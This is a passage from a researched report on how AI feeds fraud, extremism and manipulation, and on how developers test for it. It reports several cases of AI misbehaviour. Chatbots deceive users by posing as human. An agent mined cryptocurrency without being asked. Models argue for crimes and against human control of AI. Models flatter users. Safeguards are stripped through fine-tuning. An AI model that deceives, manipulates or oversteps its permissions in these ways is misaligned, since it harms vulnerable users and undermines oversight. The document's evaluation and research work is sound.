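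Broader lists of deaths connected with chatbots mix very different events. Some include people who only looked up information before a suicide. Others include a 76-year-old man who was fatally injured in a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman, and a woman with epilepsy whose parents say she gave up her medication on ChatGPT's advice. The last two cases could be serious failures, but one involves deception and the other bad medical advice, so neither shows that chatbots talk people into violence.

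A case usually gets onto a list of violence linked to chatbots because the chat log survived, someone read it, and a relative, lawyer or police officer made it public. These lists don't include killers who used a chatbot only for unrelated things, such as recipes. This makes the link between chatbots and violence look stronger than it would in a random sample of killings.

The number of lawsuits also depends on who can find a lawyer. Mathias Habib's father waited three months for information from Lebanese investigators and eventually contacted lawyers in the United States. His family is the first from the Middle East in the San Francisco group, although people use ChatGPT all over the world. The rise from 13 cases to 33 in ten months reflects how quickly families sued and joined the group. Deaths did not necessarily rise at the same rate, since some of the later suits concern deaths in 2025.

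### Cases that nobody counts

Tallies also miss real harm. A user can delete a conversation, as the note in the Gates case recommended, or die without sharing their phone password. Raine's parents found the chats because they searched his phone. Another American family learned five months after their daughter's suicide that she had spent months talking to a ChatGPT "therapist". Many families presumably never look. Police have little reason to search for a chatbot's influence when the killer and the motive seem obvious, and people who become violent without killing anyone rarely make the news.

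Harm that a chatbot prevents is even harder to count. Someone who calls a helpline or puts down a weapon after a conversation has no reason to publish the log, and no relative will sue. If ChatGPT reduced killings among its users by 1%, it would save 360 people a year, and no one would know who they were. Chail's case provides rare evidence of prevented harm, which we have only because police arrested him and asked why he had stopped.

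The existing cases therefore can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent. Developers need not wait for that answer before fixing plainly dangerous replies, such as telling a man that his mother is trying to poison him. A chatbot shouldn't give such replies even if it saves more people than it harms.

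## How could offenders use AI to recruit, defraud or stir up conflict?

Fraud gangs use chatbots in their daily work, and extremist groups make propaganda with AI. Researchers know much less about whether AI persuades anyone to join such a group, and an AI that hires people for a crime is still mostly hypothetical. Unlike in most of the cases of violence and suicide, someone here intends to cause harm and chooses AI as a tool.

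### Romance and investment scams

In a romance-baiting scam, an offender befriends or courts a stranger online, then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, which often run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The interviewees included 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work.

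The scam has three stages, and the gangs use AI differently in each:

| Stage | What the gang does | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Messages large numbers of strangers and keeps those who seem to have money and to be lonely or trusting | Some gangs generate varied opening messages |
| Trust | Chats every day for weeks or months behind an invented, usually wealthy persona | Most gangs translate, polish and draft replies with a chatbot, and swap faces in short video calls |
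| Request | Moves the victim to a fake investment site and presses for more and more money | Senior staff still handle this stage |

At the request stage, the site shows false profits and often lets the victim withdraw a small sum, which makes it look genuine. When the victim later tries to withdraw more, the gang invents fees or technical faults. The AI trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' investment game learned much the same strategy.

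In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built their trust. This work consists of scripted text messages, so AI could in principle do most of it. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day, but none described an AI running the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than the models. The researchers predict full automation as prices fall and police raid more compounds.

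Researchers also tested whether an AI could do a scammer's job. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and told to deny being an AI. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

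Volunteers reported trusting the AI more than their human partners and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. One volunteer asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

Those percentages represent ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Because every volunteer had both partners, the gap would be statistically significant on an exact test only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, as the human's was a puzzle game and the AI's was a productivity tool. The human partners were staff doing this among their regular duties, without the months of practice that real scammers have.

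The finding about trust is more solid than the one about compliance, but the volunteers had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas many real targets ignore the first message. Installing a free app for a new friend is also much less risky than sending them your savings. On the other hand, most of the volunteers were graduates, and a lonely person who wants the relationship to be real may be easier to fool.

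### AI-written phishing

Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to get people to click a link, enter a password or send money. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim.

Researchers recruited 108 members of two organisations for older people in California and sent each of them one to three emails written by AI models. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Twelve participants (11%) clicked a link, and 4.5% of the 268 emails got a click. With so few participants, the true share of people who would click could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. Emails from Meta's model got the most clicks, 8 from 91 emails, but the stories in the emails also varied, so the results can't be used to rank the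 models.

The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which probably made them more careful. Someone who clicks also doesn't necessarily lose money. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank stopped the payment.

Heiding and Lermen sent no human-written emails for comparison, so their study can't show whether AI makes phishing more effective. Older research gives a rough idea of how well phishing worked without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, describes a 2017 experiment in which 13.3% of 7,225 students clicked a link in a simulated phishing email. When the email threatened their course registration, 37.3% clicked. Another study, covering about 62,000 employees at a British public body, found that cues of authority and urgency both increased clicking, and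 that authority had the larger effect.

Students and pensioners may react differently, so the gap between 4.5% and 13.3% doesn't mean that AI writes worse emails. But the choice of story evidently matters a lot, and human fraudsters have long known how to pick one. A 2024 experiment with 101 people, also by Heiding, Lermen and others, made a more direct comparison. An AI looked up each person online and wrote them a personal email, and 54% clicked. Emails by human experts also got 54%, and generic ones 12%. The AI did in minutes what takes a person far longer.

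### Extremist propaganda

Extremist groups use AI mainly to produce more material, more cheaply and in more languages. Rita Katz of SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists online, wrote in 2024 that one person with AI tools could make in hours what had taken whole teams weeks or months (quoted in ADF Magazine, 2026). Islamic State operatives used such tools to create News Harvest, a programme in which AI-generated newsreaders report the group's attacks. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has also reported extremists' use of synthetic audio and video and multilingual messaging, according to World Border Congress.

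*Beyond Messaging*, a trends report published in September 2026 by the secretariat of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTED, 2026), mainly argues that propaganda has become part of how terrorist groups operate. They use it to recruit, raise money and govern territory, and they change it faster than governments can change their laws. Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026) lists AI among several emerging trends in the report, alongside recruitment through video games and the spread of execution footage. Many groups reach teenagers without chatbots, through violent games they have designed or modified.

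Natalia Gherman, head of the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), told the Security Council that extremists look for vulnerable young people on social media and in games, and that AI is making this faster, more widespread and more precise, according to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026). Another UN official said in February that terrorist groups increasingly use AI to radicalise and recruit people, including children (UN News, 2026). These statements are good evidence that groups are using AI, but they don't include figures for how many recruits it has brought in.

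### Does AI recruit anyone new?

Since the beginning of 2025, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague have identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI. Their analysis, *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), focuses on how plotters prepared their attacks, so the count does little to explain why they became extremists. ICCT also describes a Cambridge University project in which members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said they used chatbots "a lot" to improve their operations. These men had already joined the group, so their chatbot use does little to explain why they did so.

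AI may be taking over some of the work of the "virtual planners" Islamic State once had, members in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers online and urged them to attack. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* that lone attackers now get some of that support from chatbots such as ChatGPT, though humans have not been replaced. A sympathiser who uses a chatbot doesn't need to find a planner or risk that the planner is an undercover officer.

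Some chatbots play extremist characters. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, wrote in 2024 that a bot posing as an Islamic State leader had tried to recruit him on Character.ai, a site where users create characters. Hall, a lawyer, had gone looking for such a bot, and his account doesn't show that one has recruited anybody. His warning about terrorist chatbots attracted so much attention that GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published an examination of the evidence behind it.

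In a separate article, GNET considers it more likely in the near term that a lonely user will radicalise while talking to a chatbot that no terrorist group made. Thousands of people have talked to characters based on real murderers and school shooters, but GNET calls radicalisation by this route rare. Curiosity, bad taste and an interest in true crime probably explain most of the conversations. Such characters are part of a wider hobby of building harmful chatbots. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a study of the online communities involved, covers violent extremist characters alongside bots that encourage eating disorders.

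Researchers have begun to test these systems more methodically. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, compares general chatbots, Islamic chatbots and a character modelled on Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian writer whose work inspired many jihadists. It rates each on whether it approves of jihadist ideas, partly legitimises them, stays neutral or urges caution.

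The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online extremism, ran a larger test for *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026). Its researchers posed as users at three stages of radicalisation: curious or aggrieved, already convinced, and moving toward action. They asked chatbots about antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant ideas. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that the study ran 180 tests on ten systems, with 1,800 prompts and replies, or about ten exchanges per test. The worry is that a chatbot that keeps validating a grievance can gradually make hostility seem justified, with nobody else present to object. Tests like these can show how chatbots respond to extremist views, but because the users are researchers, they can't measure whether chatbots turn people into extremists.

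Reviews of the wider evidence are cautious about how much AI will change terrorism. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (CTC Sentinel, May 2026) finds that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but that there is limited evidence it changes the nature of terrorism. It describes many feared threats as hypothetical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) also expects AI to lower barriers rather than transform terrorism overnight. Broekaert and Clarke add that analysts tend to assume each new technology will bring mass radicalisation.

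None of this evidence identifies a person who would not have joined an extremist group without AI. Such people may exist but are hard to find, because recruits who saw AI-made videos usually saw a lot of other propaganda too. For now, AI more plausibly affects people who already sympathise. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, argue that the time between recruitment and violence has shortened over 25 years and that AI could shorten it further. That would fit the petition experiments, where the chatbot mostly got existing supporters to act.

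### Hiring people for a crime

An AI agent with a payment card doesn't have to persuade anyone that a crime is right. It can pay someone to run an errand without telling them what the errand is for. In Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook calls the people who run such errands "taskers" and describes three scenarios:

- **The misaligned agent:** a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to register the company and organise meetings. The user never wanted a crime.
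- **The criminal user:** someone gets around an agent's safeguards and has it plan a bank robbery. The agent hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it somewhere.
- **The team of agents:** a user orders several agents to commit a crime, and these hire the taskers, so that responsibility is spread across many people and programs.

The scheme depends on splitting a plan into tasks that are legal and look harmless on their own. A person who rents out a van has no reason to suspect a robbery. In a human conspiracy, each accomplice who learns the plan might refuse or go to the police, just as most human assistants in the die-rolling experiments refused to cheat fully. Taskers who don't know the plan can't refuse to join it or report it. Their ignorance may also protect them from conviction, and Krook argues that in some cases nobody would be liable.

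People have already used this method without AI. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at an airport in Malaysia. Both said the men who hired them had told them it was a prank for a television show. If their account is true, hired strangers can carry out even a murder without understanding what they are doing. In this case, though, human organisers rehearsed the women in person.

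The idea that an AI could organise something similar is conjecture. The closest thing to a demonstration is RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can advertise physical tasks for people to do. Krook found listings for taking photographs, tasting food and surveying a school in Haiti. One was for someone to meet the agent's user, David, outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

Software can post a job for a human on the site, and the technical connection works. But this doesn't show that many people take the jobs, or that agents come up with them. David could have asked for his Pepsi as a joke. The site also discloses little about how it is run and funded, and some users call it a scam. None of the listings that Krook describes was part of a crime. On larger platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, which were built for human customers, an agent would need a user's login or card details, which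 would leave a trail to the user.

There is better evidence for the separate parts of the scenarios. In one case that Krook cites, an agent belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked, which suggests that an agent can break rules its user never mentioned. In another, hackers had Claude carry out most of a cyberattack on about thirty organisations, which succeeded in a few cases. This suggests that an agent can coordinate a long criminal task. Neither case involved hired people, who may turn up late, ask questions or lose interest if the job seems odd.

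### Turning groups against each other

Messages that promote violence between groups often work by changing what the audience thinks is happening. Insults and blame make members of the other group seem less deserving of sympathy. Rumours describe a specific outrage, such as an attack on a child, and people pass them on before anyone can check them. A rumour that comes from several accounts seems to have several witnesses.

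Messages that present violence as self-defence are especially dangerous. They claim that the other group is about to attack, so people who would never start a fight believe they are protecting their families. The claim can also be self-fulfilling, because if one side arms itself out of fear, the other sees the weapons and has a reason to believe its own rumours.

Such messages can contribute to mass killing. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, a radio station called on Hutus to attack Tutsis. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages with good and poor reception, and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence. Other causes included militias and local officials who organised the killing.

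AI can write propaganda that is almost as persuasive as propaganda written by people. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia and Iran, several of which accused the United States of misconduct in the Middle East. They had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims, then surveyed more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version.

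Agreeing with an accusation against a government is far from supporting violence against one's neighbours. The DeepMind experiments linked disparaging an outside group to more persuasion, but did not measure hostility. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried to make beliefs more extreme, but only in simulation. One language model played a person with a given background, and another tried to radicalise that character. This worked best when the second model built on a belief the character already held. Human extremists often recruit this way too, but a model playing a person may give in where a real person would get annoyed and leave.

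Governments and their contractors have used AI in influence campaigns. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write and translate posts. It found no sign that AI had meaningfully increased their audience. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it began to use AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as its earlier ones. The researchers did not trace any conflict to the articles.

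### Conversations that calm people down

The same abilities can weaken false and hostile beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Some of the same researchers later worked with the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, to test this method on antisemitic conspiracy theories. It reduced belief in the theories, and participants who had started with a poor opinion of Jews came to view them more favourably.

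AI can also help people talk to each other. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle, Busby and others, Americans who disagreed about gun control chatted in pairs, and an AI suggested more considerate ways for some of them to phrase their messages. Their partners found the conversations better and became more respectful of the opposing side, although participants' views on guns changed little. GNET describes early research on chatbots meant to draw people away from extremism and fill gaps in what youth workers and other practitioners can offer online.

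This doesn't make AI a peaceful influence on balance, because its effect depends on its instructions. When Costello and colleagues later instructed a version of GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories, it increased belief about as much as it had reduced it when arguing against them. Someone convinced that the neighbouring group is planning a massacre is also unlikely to sign up for a chat that will correct them, whereas rumours reach them through friends.

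### What AI changes for an offender

Lower costs matter most in fraud, because a fraudster will pursue a target only if

chance of payment × amount > cost of the conversation

AI could make it profitable for scam gangs to pursue people they now drop early. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 target in 200 pays $5,000, an average of $25 each. A gang would lose money if weeks of chat cost $60 in wages per target, but make money if AI cut that to $10. Gangs do screen out people with little money or persistent doubts, and cheaper conversation would give them less reason to. AI translation also widens the pool of possible victims. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let operators write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian with native-level fluency.

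Offenders can use AI to make more videos, but people don't gain more time to watch them, and platforms delete accounts. ISD's *Coordinating through Chaos* (2026) describes how Islamic State's supporters respond to deletions by opening three accounts for every one they lose, a tactic that worked for years without AI. People may also stop answering friendly strangers if such strangers start writing to everyone every day.

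The need for trust still limits how far offenders can rely on AI when the stakes are high. Some scam gangs have experienced staff make the final request to a victim, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. A violent group must also trust the recruit, who could be an informer, and a chatbot's assessment is a poor substitute for the judgment of someone who knows the person.

These limits matter less to a fraudster than to a terrorist group. A scam is profitable if one target in several hundred falls for it, and the victim only has to send money from home. A group that wants fighters needs people who will leave their families, obey orders and risk death, and the cost of messaging was never the main obstacle to recruiting them. The exception is an attack by one person, which requires no vetting or travel to a war zone, so a group that reaches a million people with cheap propaganda may need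 only one of them to act.

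## How do developers test for manipulation and limit it?

Developers test models for manipulation with fixed sets of prompts, simulated users and human volunteers. These methods can give very different results for the same model. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well below its danger threshold for manipulation. Three months later, outside researchers reported that the model would argue in favour of almost any crime they named, including mass murder. Both findings can be right, because DeepMind measured how well the model changed people's minds, while the outside researchers measured whether it would try to persuade them.

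### Prompts, simulated users and volunteers

The cheapest method is to send every model the same prompts and have another model grade the replies. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to elicit six undesirable behaviours, such as flattering users, posing as a friend to keep them talking, and favouring the developer's own products. The researchers found these behaviours in 48% of replies from 14 models. Anyone can repeat the test on a new model and compare the scores. But DarkBench grades single replies, so it would miss a chatbot that pleads with the user to stay only after an hour of conversation. Developers could also train a model to do well on the published prompts without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

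Developers can test longer conversations by simulating the user. In OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, one model has to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the game particularly simple and concludes that a model that does this poorly poses no significant risk of advanced persuasion. The game is weak evidence for that conclusion because it has little in common with manipulation such as keeping a lonely person talking.

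Developers can find out whether anyone's beliefs changed only by testing human volunteers, as DeepMind did in a study of 10,101 people. Such studies are slow and expensive, and ethics rules prevent them from covering the most dangerous topics.

### Will the model try?

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, found a way to test those subjects without volunteers. Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) ignores whether persuasion succeeds and records only whether the model attempts it:

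1. The researchers take one of 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless facts to serious crimes.
2. A language model plays a person who rejects the statement, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, and writes that person's opening message.
3. The model under test gets an instruction to persuade this person that the statement is right, and replies.
4. A judge model marks the reply 1 if it tries to persuade and 0 if it doesn't. Another model checks for outright refusals.
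5. The simulated person answers, and the cycle repeats for three rounds. The main results use the first reply.

The crime statements urged the reader to commit violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture or the sexual assault of minors. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100. When the researchers directly asked it to help with the same crimes, it refused every time. OpenAI had evidently trained the model not to help a user commit a crime, but had done much less to stop it from persuading someone else to commit one.

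Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests hosted by the UK government, includes a version of this test called *APE*. It was run in March 2026 on three models from 2025, at a total cost of about $16. The table shows how often each model tried to persuade in its first reply.

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 100% | 79% | 13% |
| Controversial issues | 99% | 96% | 61% |
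| Undermining human control of AI | 98% | 93% | 20% |
| Serious crimes | 10% | 3% | 0% |

Some newer models refuse to argue for extreme positions more often than their predecessors did, while another refuses less often. Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026) that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for serious crimes. These models also declined 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI, which earlier versions had hardly ever declined. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had argued for about 35% of the crimes. All three companies have since released newer models.

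The Gemini figures depend heavily on the settings. The standard instruction presents the task as research and tells the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those lines, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on serious crimes was 75%. The rate was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly before answering and about 25% when it reasoned at length. Rates also rose and fell from one Gemini version to the next. After the researchers warned Google, the company cut the rate of attempts to encourage violence and child abuse by about 50 percentage points in mid-2025, but the improvement disappeared in the next major model.

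The judge model seems accurate enough to detect differences this large. It agreed with human raters on 84% of a sample that deliberately included many unusual cases. When Kowal and colleagues tried five different judges on GPT-4o's replies about crimes, the measured rate ranged from 56% to 74%.

### Why willingness needs its own measure

Testing whether a model will attempt manipulation is useful even when the attempts fail, because an attempt that fails with one person may work on another. Someone using AI to recruit for a terrorist group can keep trying after thousands of failures. Nobody can ethically measure how often such recruitment succeeds, so a test that measured only success would leave out the worst cases. A model's willingness to manipulate and its success at it also need different remedies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't make it any less persuasive when someone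 gets around the refusals.

APE covers only part of the problem, however. It counts any attempt to persuade, including one that uses only sound evidence, so a high score on controversial issues isn't necessarily bad. It also measures whether a model obeys an explicit order to persuade, so it tests for misuse by a person and can't detect a habit of flattery that the model acquired in training. When the researchers extended the conversations to ten rounds, attempts became less frequent as the models drifted into side issues or started flattering the simulated person. In a long conversation with a vulnerable user, that flattery may be more dangerous than attempts to persuade.

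### How realistic are simulated users?

Simulated people can be persuaded in ways that real people are not. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), volunteers rated their belief in a statement after every message from GPT-5, rather than only before and after the conversation. About half of the volunteers barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back.

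The researchers then had language models play the volunteers. As a check, they included a "persuader" that only repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false. One simulated person started with a 3% belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments against censorship left that belief at 3%, but repeating that the statement was false raised it to 92%, the opposite of the intended effect.

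The repeater, a program that repeats one sentence, ranked second of six persuaders against ordinary simulated users, ahead of four leading models. It ranked first against simulated users with extra information about how their beliefs were connected. A company that relied on these rankings could decide that its most capable model was less dangerous than the repeater.

Moore and colleagues propose a simulated person whose beliefs are explicitly linked in a Bayesian network. For example, believing that short videos damage attention makes the simulated person more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. The program splits each message into separate claims, adjusts the beliefs that each claim affects, and then writes a reply that matches the adjusted beliefs. The repeater came last when tested against this simulated person.

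A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving the new simulation 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary simulation about 65. But in a small test of how closely each simulation reproduced real people's beliefs, the average errors were almost identical (0.143 for the new simulation and 0.145 for the ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 1). The study is therefore better evidence that ordinary simulated users are unrealistic than that the new ones are realistic.

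This problem affects APE less than it does a game like MakeMeSay, because APE's judge assesses what the persuader wrote, not whether the simulated person gave in. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated person raised GPT-4o's measured willingness to persuade on crimes only from 64% to 71%.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks that could delay a model's release. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe, large-scale harm can reasonably be expected. A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that point. The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory because research on the subject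 is at an early stage.

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was still the newest that Google DeepMind listed in July. It recommends protecting a highly manipulative model against theft as strictly as one that could help with biological weapons, but no more strictly. Google DeepMind's stated reasons are that harm from manipulation would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and from loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. A model that drove a few vulnerable users to suicide would therefore probably not reach any manipulation threshold in the framework.

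Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests of the company's models on 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds than one-sided information cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative cues more often than that model, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 relative to a non-AI method, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The card doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

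Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to support a reassuring conclusion. The average odds of changing someone's mind were roughly twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for its predecessor, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference was not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think the newer model is most likely more persuasive. That is the best guess from these results, though they are also compatible with no change.

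Another criticism is that a threshold limits nothing until a model reaches it. When a reporter asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). King adds that DeepMind separately tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety. In one such test, outside evaluators sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies. The contrast with APE suggests that the wording of a request strongly affects the reply.

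### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version listed persuasion as one of four dangers to measure before releasing a model, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk. The revised framework covers only measurable dangers whose harm would be sudden or irreversible and could reach the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

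Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told Fortune that this ignored context, because persuasion can be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI. OpenAI could reply that a framework for catastrophes is the wrong place to deal with harm to individuals. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. But the old framework committed the company to holding back a model that was too persuasive, and the new test, which has no threshold, does not. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess.

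Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but left persuasion out of the company's commitments because the capability was not well enough understood. Earlier that year, the company had asked people to rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it, and found that Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as human ones. Tests like this show every reader the same single text, so they don't measure how a chatbot can persuade people by responding to their objections.

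These decisions differ partly because it is hard to choose a threshold. Persuasion is useful in a model that helps people quit smoking, and no particular score separates that model from a dangerous one. But this difficulty is a poor reason not to publish regular measurements, which would at least show whether models are becoming more manipulative.

### An instruction to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a safeguard can work. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. In the first three experiments, fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

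The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the ordinary version had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
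| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the ordinary version argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. When GPT-4o promoted the theory, people rated its arguments as stronger and trusted AI more afterward.

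The accuracy instruction cut the harmful effect by about 60% and left the beneficial one nearly intact. It worked in two ways. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give:

0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

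This is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to conversations where the model did not comply, but by this calculation weaker arguments account for almost half.

GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, behaved as if it already had such an instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, refused in 15.6% and complied in 21.4%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points, and 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

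When a chatbot corrected the false claims straight after the conversation, people's belief in the theory fell below its starting level. Arguing against a theory was also more likely to cause a large shift in belief than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far toward it.

The imbalance was even greater in what people would tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in favour of it by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that share by at most 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. But nobody published these posts, and a manipulator's victims would not normally get an immediate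 correction.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A model can mislead people with true statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. With the accuracy instruction, it still rose by 5.1. For example, a chatbot can list real government cover-ups and leave the user to infer that the theory describes another cover-up. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. A better safeguard would need to judge whether the whole argument supports its conclusion, which is much harder to automate.

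A model that puts the truth ahead of its instructions must know what is true. About one in fifty of the theories in these experiments was true, so a model that argued against all of them would mislead the people who had picked a true one. The experiments included only undecided people, so they don't show how well the safeguard would protect a committed believer.

The most serious limitation is that whoever writes the instructions can leave out the one about accuracy. GPT-5.2's results suggest that a developer can train a model to be accurate, but people who download an open model can retrain it. Begmuratov found in a student project that four open models tried to promote conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time even without retraining. Kowal and colleagues also removed the safeguards from a closed model, GPT-4o, using OpenAI's own customisation service. It then argued for 93% to 100% of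 the statements in every category of crime.

Making a model more obedient can weaken a safeguard, because a business can then more easily get its chatbot to pursue a covert goal. xAI reports that when an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4. The company attributes the increase to the model's improved ability to follow such instructions.

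### Users in distress

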